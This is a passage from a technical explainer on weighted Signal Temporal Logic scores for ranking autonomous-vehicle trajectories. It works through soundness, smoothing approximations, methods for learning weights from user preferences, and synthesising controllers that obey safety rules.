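A satisfying trajectory cannot score below zero, and a violating one cannot score above it. So no weight valuation can rank a trajectory with a negative score above one with a positive score. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) show that this limits the weights to at most p! × n! rankings of p trajectories with positive scores and n with negative scores. For A, B and C, that is two of the six possible orders, and the weighted minimum can produce both.

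| Weights (distance, speed) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | min(1, 3) = 1 | min(3, 1) = 1 | min(−1, 4) = −1 |
| (5, 1) | min(5, 3) = 3 | min(15, 1) = 1 | min(−5, 4) = −5 |
| (1, 5) | min(1, 15) = 1 | min(3, 5) = 3 | min(−1, 20) = −1 |

The order of A and B changes with the weights, but C always comes last. The speed weight has no effect on C because, once the formula is violated, only a negative part can determine the minimum.

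A ranks above B, as the user wants, whenever the distance weight is larger than the speed weight, even though A is slower and passes closer to the pedestrian. This happens because the score is the smallest weighted margin. A small weight shrinks the margin of a satisfied rule, which makes that margin more likely to determine the score. With weights of (5, 1), the scores of A and B are their speed margins, 3 and 1, so extra distance from the pedestrian would not raise either score.

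The effect reverses for broken rules. If a trajectory violated both rules by 1, weights of (5, 1) would turn the margins into −5 and −1, and the rule with the larger weight would determine the result. In an "or" formula with several satisfied alternatives, a larger weight also makes an alternative more likely to determine the result.

Mehdipour and colleagues designed their weighted minimum so that a larger weight means greater importance whether a part is satisfied or violated. They first scale the weights to sum to one, then multiply a satisfied part by 1 − w and a violated part by w. In one of their examples, the scaled weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If both parts hold with a margin of 0.25, they become 0.083 and 0.167, so the more important part sets the minimum. If both fail by 0.25, they become −0.167 and −0.083, and the more important part sets the minimum again. Both versions are sound,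 but the same learned weights mean different things in each, so anyone reading a user's priorities off the weights needs to know which version produced them.

Soundness also doesn't guarantee that a formula can express what a user likes. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues take four safe trajectories whose two margins are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8), and score them with a weighted minimum. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so most of the 24 possible rankings can't be produced. Their paper lists seven as reachable, although working through the ratios gives only six. If the designer joins the formula to a copy of itself with "or" and gives the copy its own weights, all 24 become reachable and the rule's meaning doesn't change. Joining the copy with "and" doesn't help.

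### A high score is not a wide margin

Unweighted robustness gives some protection against noise, because a minimum or maximum cannot change by more than the largest change in its inputs. Since A has a robustness of 1, it still obeys both rules if its true distances differ from the recorded ones by less than 1 m and its true speeds by less than 1 m/s.

A weighted score does not directly measure the physical margin. Multiplying both weights by 100 raises A's score from 3 to 300 but leaves the car at the same distance from the pedestrian. Dividing the score by each weight gives a lower bound on the corresponding physical margin. With weights of (5, 1), a score of 3 guarantees a distance margin of at least 3/5 = 0.6 m and a speed margin of at least 3 m/s.

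A sound score does not guarantee that the whole machine is safe. The proof shows only that a trajectory with a positive score satisfies the formula, and either the trajectory or the formula can be wrong. The model may predict a trajectory that the car does not follow, a sensor may misplace a pedestrian, or the designer may have forgotten to write a rule about cyclists. There may also be no trajectory with a positive score, or the planner may fail to find one.

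A score can also miss a violation that happens between samples. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) note in *SparseMax-∂STL* that their guarantees cover only the sampled moments, and the same applies to any score calculated from samples. A car at 4 m/s that records its position every half-second moves 2 m between samples. Suppose it drives past a pedestrian in a straight line and is closest, at 1.8 m, halfway between two samples. At each of those samples, the car is 1 m from its closest point to the pedestrian, so the recorded distance is √(1.8² + 1²), or about 2.06 m. The score is positive although the car broke the rule. Sampling more often or requiring a larger distance can prevent this error.

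### Zero scores and zero weights

A score of exactly zero can mean that a trajectory either satisfies or violates a formula. For example, a trajectory whose closest distance to the pedestrian is exactly 2 m satisfies "distance − 2 ≥ 0" and violates "not (distance − 2 ≥ 0)", but scores 0 on both. Weights can't break the tie between zero-score trajectories, because zero times any weight is zero.

Researchers differ on whether a score of exactly zero counts as satisfying the specification. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, require a score above zero, whereas Damera and colleagues accept zero. The cautious approach is to require a score above a small positive threshold, as Mehdipour and colleagues do in their control problem. The controller then rejects a few trajectories that touch a limit without crossing it.

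A weight of zero creates such ties artificially. With weights of (0, 1), C scores min(0, 4) = 0, and so do A and B. The score no longer shows C's violation, so a controller that accepts zero would accept C. Karagulle and colleagues end their proof by claiming that the signs match for all "nonnegative" weights, but the proof only works for positive ones. A negative weight is worse. With weights of (−1, 1), C scores min(1, 4) = 1, which is unsound because a violation gets a positive score. Any procedure that adjusts weights in steps must therefore keep them above zero.

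Very small weights are safe in theory but can allow rule violations in software, because numerical solvers accept small errors. In one set of experiments by Damera and colleagues, the solver met its constraints to within 0.0003. If the distance rule had a weight of 0.0001, passing 1 m too close would score −0.0001, and a solver with that tolerance would accept it. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum weight well above the tolerance.

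### Rules that demand equality

A stop sign requires a speed of exactly zero. STL can express "speed = 0" as "speed ≥ 0 and −speed ≥ 0", whose robustness is min(speed, −speed). This is 0 for a stationary car and negative for a moving one. Every legal stop therefore scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the weights cannot rank one legal stop above another. Karagulle and colleagues found such formulas common in driving, where rules often involve full stops or yes-or-no conditions such as whether a light is red.

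They replace the equality with an indicator that is plus infinity when the condition holds and minus infinity when it doesn't. Plus infinity has no effect on a minimum, so the other parts of the formula rank the legal stops. A car that keeps rolling scores minus infinity whatever the weights. Other parts of a formula can need similar treatment. For example, the stop-sign rule also requires that the car never reverses, "always (speed ≥ 0)", and a car that has stopped scores exactly 0 on that part.

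The indicator gives a car creeping at 0.01 m/s the same score as one that drives through at full speed, so a planner that improves trajectories in small steps gets no signal as the car nears a stop. A designer could instead treat any speed below, say, 0.05 m/s as stopped, which allows positive scores and gives the planner a gradient to follow. But this slightly changes the rule, and someone has to decide whether the change is acceptable.

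### Softened minimums and maximums

Many planners and learning algorithms rely on gradients, which describe how the score changes when each input changes a little. An exact minimum is awkward for them. Its gradient reflects only the smallest input, and it jumps when another input becomes the smallest. Software therefore often uses smooth approximations. *STLCG++* (2025) gives the two usual ones for the maximum of several numbers x:

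log-sum-exp = (1/τ) × log(sum of exp(τx))

softmax = average of the x values, each weighted by exp(τx)

A larger τ brings both closer to the true maximum. To approximate a minimum, the software negates the inputs, takes the soft maximum, and negates the result.

Either formula can give an unsafe trajectory a score above zero. Log-sum-exp is always higher than the true maximum when it has more than one input. Suppose a rule lets the car either stay 2 m away or drive very slowly, and the car misses both conditions by 0.1. With τ = 5, the soft score is −0.1 + (log 2)/5, or about +0.04. Softmax never exceeds the true maximum, but the minimum built from it is never below the true minimum. If the car breaks one rule by 0.05 and satisfies another by 3, the soft minimum with τ = 1 is about +0.09. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) warns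 that this kind of error makes a learned formula unreliable as a description of the data.

Gilpin and colleagues solve the problem by approximating the minimum with log-sum-exp and the maximum with softmax. Both approximations err downwards, so a positive score still proves that the trajectory obeys the rules, but a negative score no longer proves that it breaks them. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a measure "sound" if a positive score proves that the rules are obeyed and "reverse-sound" if a negative score proves that they are broken, so a smoothing method described as sound may guarantee only the first.

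The first half is enough for a planner that accepts only positive scores, but ranking trajectories requires both halves. For example, if smoothing lowers a safe trajectory's score from its true value of +0.01 to −0.09 and hardly changes an unsafe trajectory's true score of −0.02, the unsafe trajectory will rank higher.

Damera and colleagues show that unsound smoothing can lead a planner to return an unsafe path. They simulated a small wheeled robot that had to stay out of a red zone until it had reached a green one. One path cut 1.5 cm into the red zone, so its exact score was −0.015, but log-sum-exp gave +0.024. Log-sum-exp overestimates the maximum most when its inputs tie, and here all 21 inputs tied because the robot was in the green zone at all 21 moments of the time window. They then used an optimiser to find the path that needed the least control effort while keeping the log-sum-exp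 score at zero or above. It returned a path that went 5.8 cm into the red zone.

Subtracting the largest possible overestimate makes log-sum-exp sound, and with this correction the robot stayed 4.5 cm outside the zone. But the corrected version still spreads its gradient over every moment. When the researchers lengthened the robot's wait beside the zone from 3 to 130 seconds, the share of the gradient on the moments of violation fell from 0.68 to 0.19. As the wait grows, an optimiser following that gradient directs a smaller share of its changes to the part of the path that needs fixing.

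Their own approximation ignores moments whose scores are far enough from the worst one. Its share stayed at 1, and it kept the robot 8.7 cm outside the zone. But it is more pessimistic, so it rejects more of the safe paths that run close to a limit and may leave the planner with no acceptable path where space is tight.

As a simple precaution with any approximation, the designer can search with the soft score and then check the chosen trajectory with the exact one. Softening during learning is less dangerous, because any positive weights it produces are sound when used in the exact formula.

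### Comparing metres with metres per second

A weighted minimum compares margins that may have different units. Without weights, A and B both score 1 in the running example, A because its distance margin is 1 metre and B because its speed margin is 1 metre per second. If the designer records speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margins become 10.8 for A and 3.6 for B. A still scores min(1, 10.8) = 1, but B now scores min(3, 3.6) = 3, so B ranks above A although neither trajectory has changed.

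The choice of units cannot make the score unsound, because changing units only multiplies a margin by a positive number. In principle the weights can also undo its effect, but it distorts the starting point for learning and makes the weights hard to interpret. In a simulation of a robot arm working beside a person, Damera and colleagues divide each margin by its threshold. Dividing the same way here turns A's margins into 1/2 and 3/8, and B's into 3/2 and 1/8, so A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.125. In an experiment that ranks Formula 1 drivers, Karagulle and colleagues rescale every quantity to run from 0 to 1.

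If rescaling also shifts the numbers, the designer has to apply the same change to the thresholds, as Karagulle and colleagues do. Otherwise, the formula will describe a different rule.

### When the user prefers an unsafe trajectory

Suppose the user does see trajectory C and prefers it to A. Fitting that answer requires scoring C above A, which no positive weights do. A learning problem that requires weights to fit every answer then has no solution, so Karagulle and colleagues look for the weights that fit as many answers as possible.

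If the user has said "A over B" and "C over A", any valuation that weights distance more than speed fits the first answer, but no valuation fits the second, so the second has no influence on which valuation the method selects. Someone who keeps choosing rolling stops will get a car that stops fully, in whatever style best matches their choices between legal stops. If both trajectories in a pair are unsafe, the weights can still fit the answer, since they can reorder negative scores.

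Unsafe answers can do more harm when the method fits probabilities instead of counting answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, weights of (5, 1) give "A over B" a probability of 0.88 but "C over A" only 0.0003, because A leads C by 8 points. Weights of (1.1, 1) reduce that lead to 2.2 points, which raises the probability of "C over A" to 0.10. The probability of "A over B" falls to 0.52, but the two answers together are far more probable, so the fitting procedure selects the second set of weights over the first. C still ranks last, so the car is no less safe, but the weights barely preserve the preference for A over B, the only one the car could have acted on.

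Before fitting the weights, the designer can avoid this by removing every pair in which the user chose an unsafe trajectory over a safe one. The software can identify these pairs in advance because the sign of each trajectory's score doesn't depend on the weights. This works whether the user wanted the car to pass that close or just misjudged the distance in the video.

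## How to learn a user's weights without losing soundness

Once the designer has removed the pairs in which the user chose an unsafe trajectory over a safe one, the remaining answers can guide the choice of weights. The learning problem is to find weights, all above zero, such that for every answer

score of the preferred trajectory > score of the rejected trajectory

There may be no weights that fit every answer, so in their driving study Karagulle and colleagues look for weights that put the most pairs in the right order. With fifty pairs, the number in the right order must be a whole number from 0 to 50, so a maximum always exists. If some weights fit every answer, the best weights do too.

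Any positive weights keep the score sound, so a search that stops early or finds poor weights affects only how well the score matches the user's preferences.

### Answers that no weights can fit

Trajectory D from the earlier example is as close to the pedestrian as A but faster, with margins of 1 and 2 to A's 1 and 3. A passenger in a hurry might well prefer D, but no positive weights score D above A. Lowering a margin can never raise a weighted minimum or maximum, so a trajectory cannot outscore another if none of its margins is larger.

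The designer can get around this by adding a rule that nearly every drive satisfies, such as "reach the far side within 30 seconds". If A takes 22 seconds and D takes 20, their margins on the new rule are 8 and 10. With a weight of 0.05 on this rule and 1 on the others, A scores min(1, 3, 0.4) = 0.4 and D scores min(1, 2, 0.5) = 0.5, so D now ranks first.

In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning*, Karagulle and colleagues add rules to their pedestrian formula to provide more weights to learn. The rules limit acceleration to 10 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 30 m/s³. Any reasonable drive meets both limits, but they are still part of the specification, so a drive that broke one would score below zero, just like a drive that came too close to the pedestrian.

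### Why a bounded box is enough

Positive weights can be arbitrarily large, which makes them hard to search over. Karagulle and colleagues prove that the search can ignore weights above 1, because weights between 0 and 1 can produce any ranking that positive weights can. The proof rescales the weights layer by layer, as the small formula from the previous section illustrates. That formula had weights of 1 and 2 on its two predicates and 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2 on its four moments, and it gave the example trajectory a score of 6.

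1. Divide the predicate weights by the larger of the two, which gives 0.5 and 1. Multiply the moment weights by the same number, 2, which gives 3, 0.6, 6 and 2.4. The two changes cancel out, so every trajectory keeps its score.
2. Divide the moment weights by the largest of them, 6, which gives 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4. No layer above can compensate, so every score falls to a sixth of its value. The example trajectory now scores 1.

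Dividing all scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. A formula with more layers needs more steps, from the innermost layer outwards.

In the running example, weights of (5, 1) become (1, 0.2), and so do weights of (500, 100).

Rescaling the weights changes the gaps between scores, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into probabilities. With weights of (5, 1), A leads B by 2 points and the model gives "A over B" a probability of 0.88. Dividing both weights by 5, to (1, 0.2), reduces the lead to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60. A method that uses these probabilities therefore has to set the scale separately, unlike one that only counts correctly ordered pairs.

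### Random sampling

The simplest method in the driving study draws 1,000 weight valuations at random from the box, counts how many pairs each one orders correctly, and keeps the best. It uses the exact minimum and maximum, and the chance of drawing a weight of exactly zero is negligible. Karagulle and colleagues also look for weights that separate the two scores in a pair by more than 5% of the full range of scores, because they expect a controller to reflect a preference more reliably when the scores are far apart.

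The chance of drawing suitable weights depends on how much of the box fits the user's answers. The answer "A over B" requires a larger distance weight than speed weight, which is true in half of the box. If suitable weights filled 1% of the box, the chance that all 1,000 draws would miss them would be about 1 in 23,000. If they filled 0.1%, it would be 37%. A formula with an "always" over a hundred moments has at least a hundred weights, and nobody knows in advance how much of such a box fits a given user.

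### Following a gradient

A gradient method starts from one valuation and improves it in small steps. Counting pairs gives it no direction, since a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth loss, which for each pair is

loss = 1 / (1 + exp(M × (gap − ε)))

The gap is the preferred trajectory's score minus the rejected one's, M sets how steep the curve is, and ε is a small shift that discourages ties. With M = 10 and ε = 0.01, a gap of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.007 and a gap of −0.5 gives 0.994. The loss is therefore close to 0 when a pair is in the right order and close to 1 when it is not. The method also replaces the minimum and maximum with soft versions.

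The curve is almost flat at both ends, so a pair that is badly out of order has little influence on the next step. Reducing M helps but makes the loss a less accurate approximation of the count. The method can also get stuck at weights that no small step improves, so the researchers ran it from eleven starting points, ten random and one with all weights equal to 1.

Another term in the loss penalises the weights if their overall size grows well beyond its starting value. This term doesn't depend on their sign, so nothing in the loss stops a weight from becoming negative. The training steps were tiny, so this is unlikely in practice. To guarantee positive weights, a designer can adjust the logarithm of each weight instead, because the exponential of any real number is positive.

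The gradient method was much slower than random sampling. For the more complex pedestrian formula, it was too slow to converge, so the researchers left it out. The newer *STLCG++* software computes robustness and its gradient for all moments at once instead of one after another, which shortens each step but does not remove the risk of getting stuck.

### How well the weights predicted people's choices

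For each of the eight participants in the driving study, the researchers randomly split the 50 answers per scenario into 35 for training and 15 for testing, and repeated the split ten times. The table shows the average share of answers that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
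| Gradient method | 80.2% | 72.4% | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry model | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Random sampling predicted the most test answers correctly in both scenarios, but its lead was small. At the crossing, it beat the Bradley-Terry model by 3 percentage points, or 12 of the 400 answers, which is one or two per person. At the stop sign, it led by about five answers. The ten splits reuse the same fifty answers, so they do not enlarge the sample. The results suggest that requiring a sound score reduced accuracy little or not at all in these two scenarios, but they are too limited to show that it improves accuracy.

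Some of the prediction errors come from people answering inconsistently. The researchers asked the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods were less accurate for participants who answered less consistently. If someone repeats their earlier answer 80% of the time and is equally unsure about every question, they pick their usual favourite about 89% of the time, so no fixed score could predict more than about 89% of their answers on average.

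The participants were all aged 25 to 35, and three quarters were men. They saw only pairs of trajectories that a person could easily tell apart, so the accuracy figures do not cover the choices a planner often has to make between almost identical trajectories.

### Choosing the next question

To shorten the questionnaire, Karagulle and colleagues developed a method that chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It starts with a random sample of weight valuations from the box, updates their probabilities after each answer as the first section described, and finally selects the most probable valuation.

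To pick a question, the software calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) explains this quantity, the expected information gain, as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The first term is large when the software cannot predict the answer, and the second is large when the person would hesitate even with fixed preferences. A good question is therefore easy for the person to answer, but its answer is hard for the software to predict.

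In the running example, suppose only two candidates remain, (5, 1) and (1, 5), and they are equally probable. The probability that the user chooses A over B is 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.12 under the second. The average is 0.5, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two options. If the weights were known, the uncertainty would be 0.53 bits, so the gain is 0.47 bits.

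For A against D, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.5. The answer is almost as uncertain, at 0.96 bits. But most of that uncertainty would remain even if the weights were known, because neither candidate predicts a strong preference, so the gain is only 0.04 bits. The software therefore asks about A and B.

Choosing the best question one at a time may not produce the best series of questions. Finding the best series is generally too hard to compute, and the usual proof that one-at-a-time choices come close to it assumes that people never answer inconsistently. Karagulle and colleagues therefore tested their method on 100 simulated users per scenario. Each user had weights drawn from the candidates and made no errors in answering. The questions stopped when one candidate reached a probability of 99%.

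| Scenario | Median questions, chosen | Median questions, random | Mean questions, chosen | Mean questions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 10 | 25.5 | 18.1 | 37.0 |
| Overtaking | 10 | 24 | 10.4 | 26.1 |

Both ways of choosing questions found the right weights in at least 98% of runs. At the crossing, the mean number of questions is well above the median because a few runs needed a great many.

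These users' weights were easier to learn than real users' because the exact weights were among the candidates. When the true weights were left out, the selected weights agreed with the simulated user on 88.2% of all possible pairs at the crossing and 82.9% when overtaking. On the questions the software had asked, agreement was 95.3% and 97.6%. Agreement on the training questions therefore overstated how well the weights would predict the user's other answers, even for users who never made a mistake.

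### The simulator study

Eleven people then tried the method in a driving simulator. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 rule-abiding trajectories for each scenario, following simple instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious". This gave 136 possible pairs per scenario. Participants sat in the driver's seat and watched replays with the simulator's motion switched off. They answered at most 12 questions per scenario, which took less than 20 minutes. The researchers discarded one person's overtaking data, leaving 21 cases.

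The selected weights agreed with 94% of the training answers. For validation, each participant compared the trajectory that the weights ranked highest with the one ranked lowest, the one ranked in the middle and a random one. The weights predicted 79% of these answers, or about 50 of 63. In the 17 cases where the software had reached its 99% confidence threshold, they predicted 86%, or about 44 of 51. That leaves about 6 of 12 for the other four cases, the same as expected from guessing.

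The confidence level therefore looks useful as a warning. A car could keep its standard style until the confidence level for its user's weights is high enough. But this is based on only four low-confidence cases, one of which had full agreement in validation.

Even if all 63 validation answers were independent, the 79% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The questions also test only whether people like the top-ranked trajectory, not whether the rest of the ranking is right. Participants did not try any other learning method or randomly chosen questions, so the study doesn't show how much the method improves on simpler ones with real people.

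### A bound on disagreement

Karagulle and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the selected weights can disagree with the candidate that fits the user's answers best. It depends on a number u between 0 and 0.5. For each question, every candidate must give one of the two answers a probability of at least 1 − u, and therefore give the other at most u. The researchers achieve this by scaling up the outermost weights until every score gap is large enough. The bound is

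agreement ≥ 1 − log(1 − u) / log(u)

In the simulator study u was 0.36. Log(0.64) is −0.446 and log(0.36) is −1.022, so the bound is 1 − 0.437, or about 0.56.

The proof compares two extreme candidates. The best-fitting candidate agrees with all twelve of a user's answers but gives each only the minimum probability, 0.64, so its probability for all twelve is 0.64¹², or 0.0047. The rival gives a probability near 1 to the answers it agrees with and 0.36 to those it contradicts. If the rival contradicts five answers, its total is about 0.36⁵, or 0.0060, and the software selects it. If it contradicts six, its total is about 0.0022, and the software keeps the best-fitting candidate. The selected weights can therefore contradict at most five of the twelve answers.

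The bound applies only to questions the user has answered, so the guaranteed 56% should be compared with the 94% agreement in training, not the 79% in validation. The weights did far better than the bound, as one would expect from a worst-case result.

The proof also assumes that the best-fitting candidate agrees with every answer. This condition matters because real users are inconsistent, and the bound can fail without it. Suppose the best candidate agrees with eleven of twelve answers but gives the other a probability of one in a million. Its total is then about 7 in a billion. A rival that contradicts all twelve answers, giving each a probability of 0.36, has a total of about 5 in a million. The software would therefore select the rival, even though the two candidates agree on only one of the twelve questions.

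A smaller u gives a stronger bound, which would be 0.98 with u = 0.05. But choosing a small u means assuming that users are very decisive, so a single contrary answer nearly eliminates a candidate. In simulations with small values of u, many candidates fitted the training answers equally well, and the selected one predicted other answers poorly. Values between 0.32 and 0.46 worked best, and with them the method found the right weights in fewer than 12 questions. The researchers therefore accepted a weaker guarantee about past answers to get better predictions of new ones.

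### Turning products into sums

Neither random sampling nor gradient descent can show that no better weights exist. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle and colleagues rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Solvers track the value of the best solution found so far and a bound that no solution can beat. When the two are equal, that solution is provably optimal.

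The obstacle is that weights at different levels of a formula multiply each other, so the constraints are not linear. One of their examples is a formula requiring a quantity to lie between 0 and 5 at some moment from 3 to 5. A trajectory has the values −1, 4 and 2 at those moments. Its margins above the lower limit are −1, 4 and 2, and its margins below the upper limit are 6, 1 and 3. Let a and b be the weights on the two limits, and m₃, m₄ and m₅ the weights on the moments. The score is

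max( m₃ × min(−a, 6b), m₄ × min(4a, b), m₅ × min(2a, 3b) )

The first of the three terms is negative for all positive weights and the other two are positive, so the first can never be the maximum and structural pruning removes it. For a trajectory with a positive score, pruning removes every part with a negative or zero score, and for a trajectory with a negative score, it removes every part with a positive or zero score. The software can do this before learning the weights.

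All the remaining numbers are positive, so they have logarithms. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition and preserves order, which means that the minimum and maximum still pick out the same parts. Writing A, B, M₄ and M₅ for the logarithms of the weights, the logarithm of the score is

max( M₄ + min(A + 1.39, B), M₅ + min(A + 0.69, B + 1.10) )

The numbers 1.39, 0.69 and 1.10 are the logarithms of 4, 2 and 3, which come from the trajectory. The unknowns now appear only in sums. For a trajectory with a negative score, the software takes logarithms of the absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum.

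Variables that can only be 0 or 1 take care of the maximum and minimum. To set z to the larger of x and y, a standard encoding uses one such variable, c, and a large constant K:

- z ≥ x and z ≥ y
- z ≤ x + K × (1 − c)
- z ≤ y + K × c

If c is 1, the second line forces z to equal x, and the third has no effect. If c is 0, the third line forces z to equal y. Another variable for each pair records whether the preferred trajectory scores higher, and the solver maximises the sum of these variables.

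At the end, the software recovers each weight by taking the exponential of its logarithm, so every weight is positive. A lower limit on the logarithms also rules out the very small weights that can cause the problems described in the previous section.

### A robot and a motor race

The researchers first tried the method on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions, continue to a third and avoid a forbidden square. They generated ten trajectories with random weights and grouped them into five pairs. They then learned weights from three sets of answers: an original set, the same set with one answer reversed, and the same set with all five reversed. The three sets led to visibly different routes, which shows that the method responds to small changes in the answers. No person took part, so the experiment does not show that anyone would like the result.

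The larger test used Formula 1 results from the Monza Grand Prix. The task was to learn weights that rank drivers in their finishing order, using the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races for training and the 2025 race for testing. The formula had five parts: laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. Accuracy is the share of all driver pairs that the score puts in the right order.

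The solver started from the best of 10,000 random samples and ran for up to four hours on a 32-core computer. For comparison, the researchers averaged the results of 1,000 runs of random sampling, each with 10,000 samples. They also tested a shorter formula without the lap-time rule.

| Formula | Cars that retired or did not start | Random sampling, training | Random sampling, test | Solver, training | Solver, test |
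|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Excluded | 86.7% | 82.5% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| Full | Included | 81.2% | 78.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| No lap times | Excluded | 86.7% | 82.5% | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| No lap times | Included | 81.3% | 78.9% | 90.2% | 64.7% |

The solver was built to fit the training races, and it fitted them better than random sampling in every row. On the test race with retired cars excluded, it did slightly worse than the average for random sampling, 81.7% against 82.5%. A race with twenty cars has at most 190 pairs, so this difference is one or two pairs. With retired cars included, the full formula did 6.5 points better than random sampling, but the random results had a standard deviation of 10.4 points.

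The last row clearly shows overfitting. Without the lap-time rule and with retired cars included, the solver ordered 90.2% of the training pairs correctly but only 64.7% of the test pairs. Retirements often come from collisions and breakdowns, which have little to do with how a car will perform the following year. A thorough search is more likely than a weaker one to find weights that happen to fit these results. The same could happen when a car owner answers a dozen questions and makes a few careless mistakes. The researchers suggest penalizing large weights more heavily or using a formula that represents the task better.

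The four-hour limit also means that these weights need not be optimal, despite the paper's title, and the training results hint that some were not. If every car obeyed the lap-time rule, the solver could make that rule irrelevant by giving it relatively large weights, so the full formula should fit the training races at least as well as the short one. But with retired cars included, the fit was 85.3% for the full formula and 90.2% for the short one. The solver may have run out of time, but the gap could also come from the penalty on large weights or from cars that broke the rule.

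Karagulle and colleagues present the weights as directly interpretable and use them to list what matters most in a race. Starting position ranks first when retired cars are excluded. When they are included, lap times rank first and starting position third. But in their earlier work on choosing questions, they warned that the size of a weight is hard to interpret. The order of the trajectories is easier to check, since a user can look at the top few and say whether the order is right.

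All these methods need an expert to write the formula first. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) addresses the separate problem of learning the formula itself through questions.

### Which rankings a formula can learn

A better search for weights cannot help if no weights make the formula produce the user's ranking. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle and colleagues give a test that a designer could run before asking users any questions. It looks for weights that give every trajectory a score of exactly 1, with each score determined by a different combination of predicate and time. If such weights exist, a small change to the weight on one combination raises or lowers one trajectory's score without affecting the others, so every ranking is possible.

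They applied the test to the robot's formula and twelve trajectories that completed the task. It found no such weights, probably because several of the trajectories were nearly the same. This doesn't prove that some rankings are impossible, since the test can fail even when every ranking is possible. They also found that the formula can produce every ranking of some set of 45 trajectories, the largest number they could check within an hour. But a real robot might not be able to follow all 45.

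A formula that can produce any ranking can also reproduce any mistake in the user's answers, and a short questionnaire can't determine the full ranking. The 17 trajectories in the simulator study can be ranked in about 356 trillion ways, but twelve questions with two options each have only 4,096 possible sets of answers. The formula and the random choice of candidate weights determine what the answers leave open.

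Two of the pedestrian trajectories in that study had similar distances to the pedestrian throughout. The learned weights ranked them second and eleventh for one participant, and thirteenth and fifth for another. Karagulle and colleagues take this as a sign that the logic captures more than simple similarity between trajectories. But none of the six participants whose question logs they examined had been asked to compare the two, so the study does not show whether either participant would have agreed with the order.

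## From a sound objective to a controller that obeys the rules

The professional drivers in the simulator study recorded 17 trajectories per scenario, and the learned weights can rank them. But a car that meets a different pedestrian at a different speed needs a trajectory that nobody has recorded. The weights can score a finished trajectory, but they don't supply the acceleration and steering that would produce a good one or show whether the car could physically follow it. In their first driving study, Karagulle and colleagues learned the formula but left the controller for later work.

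Engineers can show that a controller satisfies a formula in two ways. In verification, they build the controller first and then check whether the car it controls meets the specification. In correct-by-construction synthesis, the computation that produces the control inputs also establishes that the car will meet the specification. Usually many controllers meet the same rules. One might pass the pedestrian at 2.1 m, while another might wait twenty metres back until the road is empty. Synthesis therefore needs a further criterion for choosing among controllers, and a learned score can provide it.

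### Why the best-scoring trajectory obeys the rules

A specification is realizable if the modelled system, starting from its present state, can produce at least one trajectory that meets it. It is strictly realizable if at least one such trajectory scores above zero. Take a planner that searches every trajectory the model can produce and returns the one with the highest score:

1. If the specification is strictly realizable, some trajectory has a positive score.
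2. The planner's trajectory scores at least as high as that one, so its score is positive too.
3. Because the score is sound, a trajectory with a positive score obeys the rules.

Because weights never change a score's sign, a specification that is strictly realizable with every weight set to 1 is strictly realizable for every user. A designer can check this before asking anyone a question.

The starting state matters. Suppose the car is travelling at 6 m/s, can brake at most at 5 m/s², and has no room to steer around a pedestrian standing in its lane. It needs 6² / (2 × 5) = 3.6 m to stop.

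| Pedestrian's distance ahead | Gap after the hardest braking | Best distance margin | The rules are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m | 2.4 m | 0.4 | strictly realizable |
| 5.6 m | 2.0 m | 0 | realizable, but not strictly |
| 5.0 m | 1.4 m | −0.6 | not realizable |

At 5.6 m the best possible score is exactly zero, and soundness doesn't determine whether a score of zero means the rule is satisfied. A rule that requires a full stop has this problem from every starting state, unless the designer rewrites the equality as described earlier.

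### What can break the argument

The argument assumes strict realizability, an optimiser that reaches a positive score, an exact model and correct measurements. If either of the first two assumptions fails, the failure is visible in the score.

With the pedestrian 5 m ahead, a planner that only maximises the score will still return a trajectory, probably the hardest braking available, but its score will be negative. Braking that hard may be sensible, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. (The next section discusses rules that cannot all hold.) A weak optimiser can also return a negative score when a positive one exists, for example if it gets stuck on a path that passes the pedestrian on the narrow side. The guarantee covers any trajectory with a positive score, not only the best one, so stopping the search early may reduce the user's comfort but not their safety. The software can compute the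 exact score of whatever the search returns and reject anything at or below zero.

Errors in the model or the measurements give no such warning, because the planner calculates the score from the modelled trajectory and the measured positions. With the pedestrian 6 m ahead, the plan has a margin of 0.4 m. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 4.5 m to stop and ends up 1.5 m from the pedestrian. If the brakes work as modelled but a camera places the pedestrian half a metre too far away, the car stops 1.9 m from the pedestrian. In both cases the car breaks the rule even though the plan's score was positive.

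Pedestrians also move, so a planner that computes a whole trajectory in advance must predict where the pedestrian will be at every moment of it. A wrong prediction is as harmful as a wrong measurement.

### 4C: learned weights and a recorded drive

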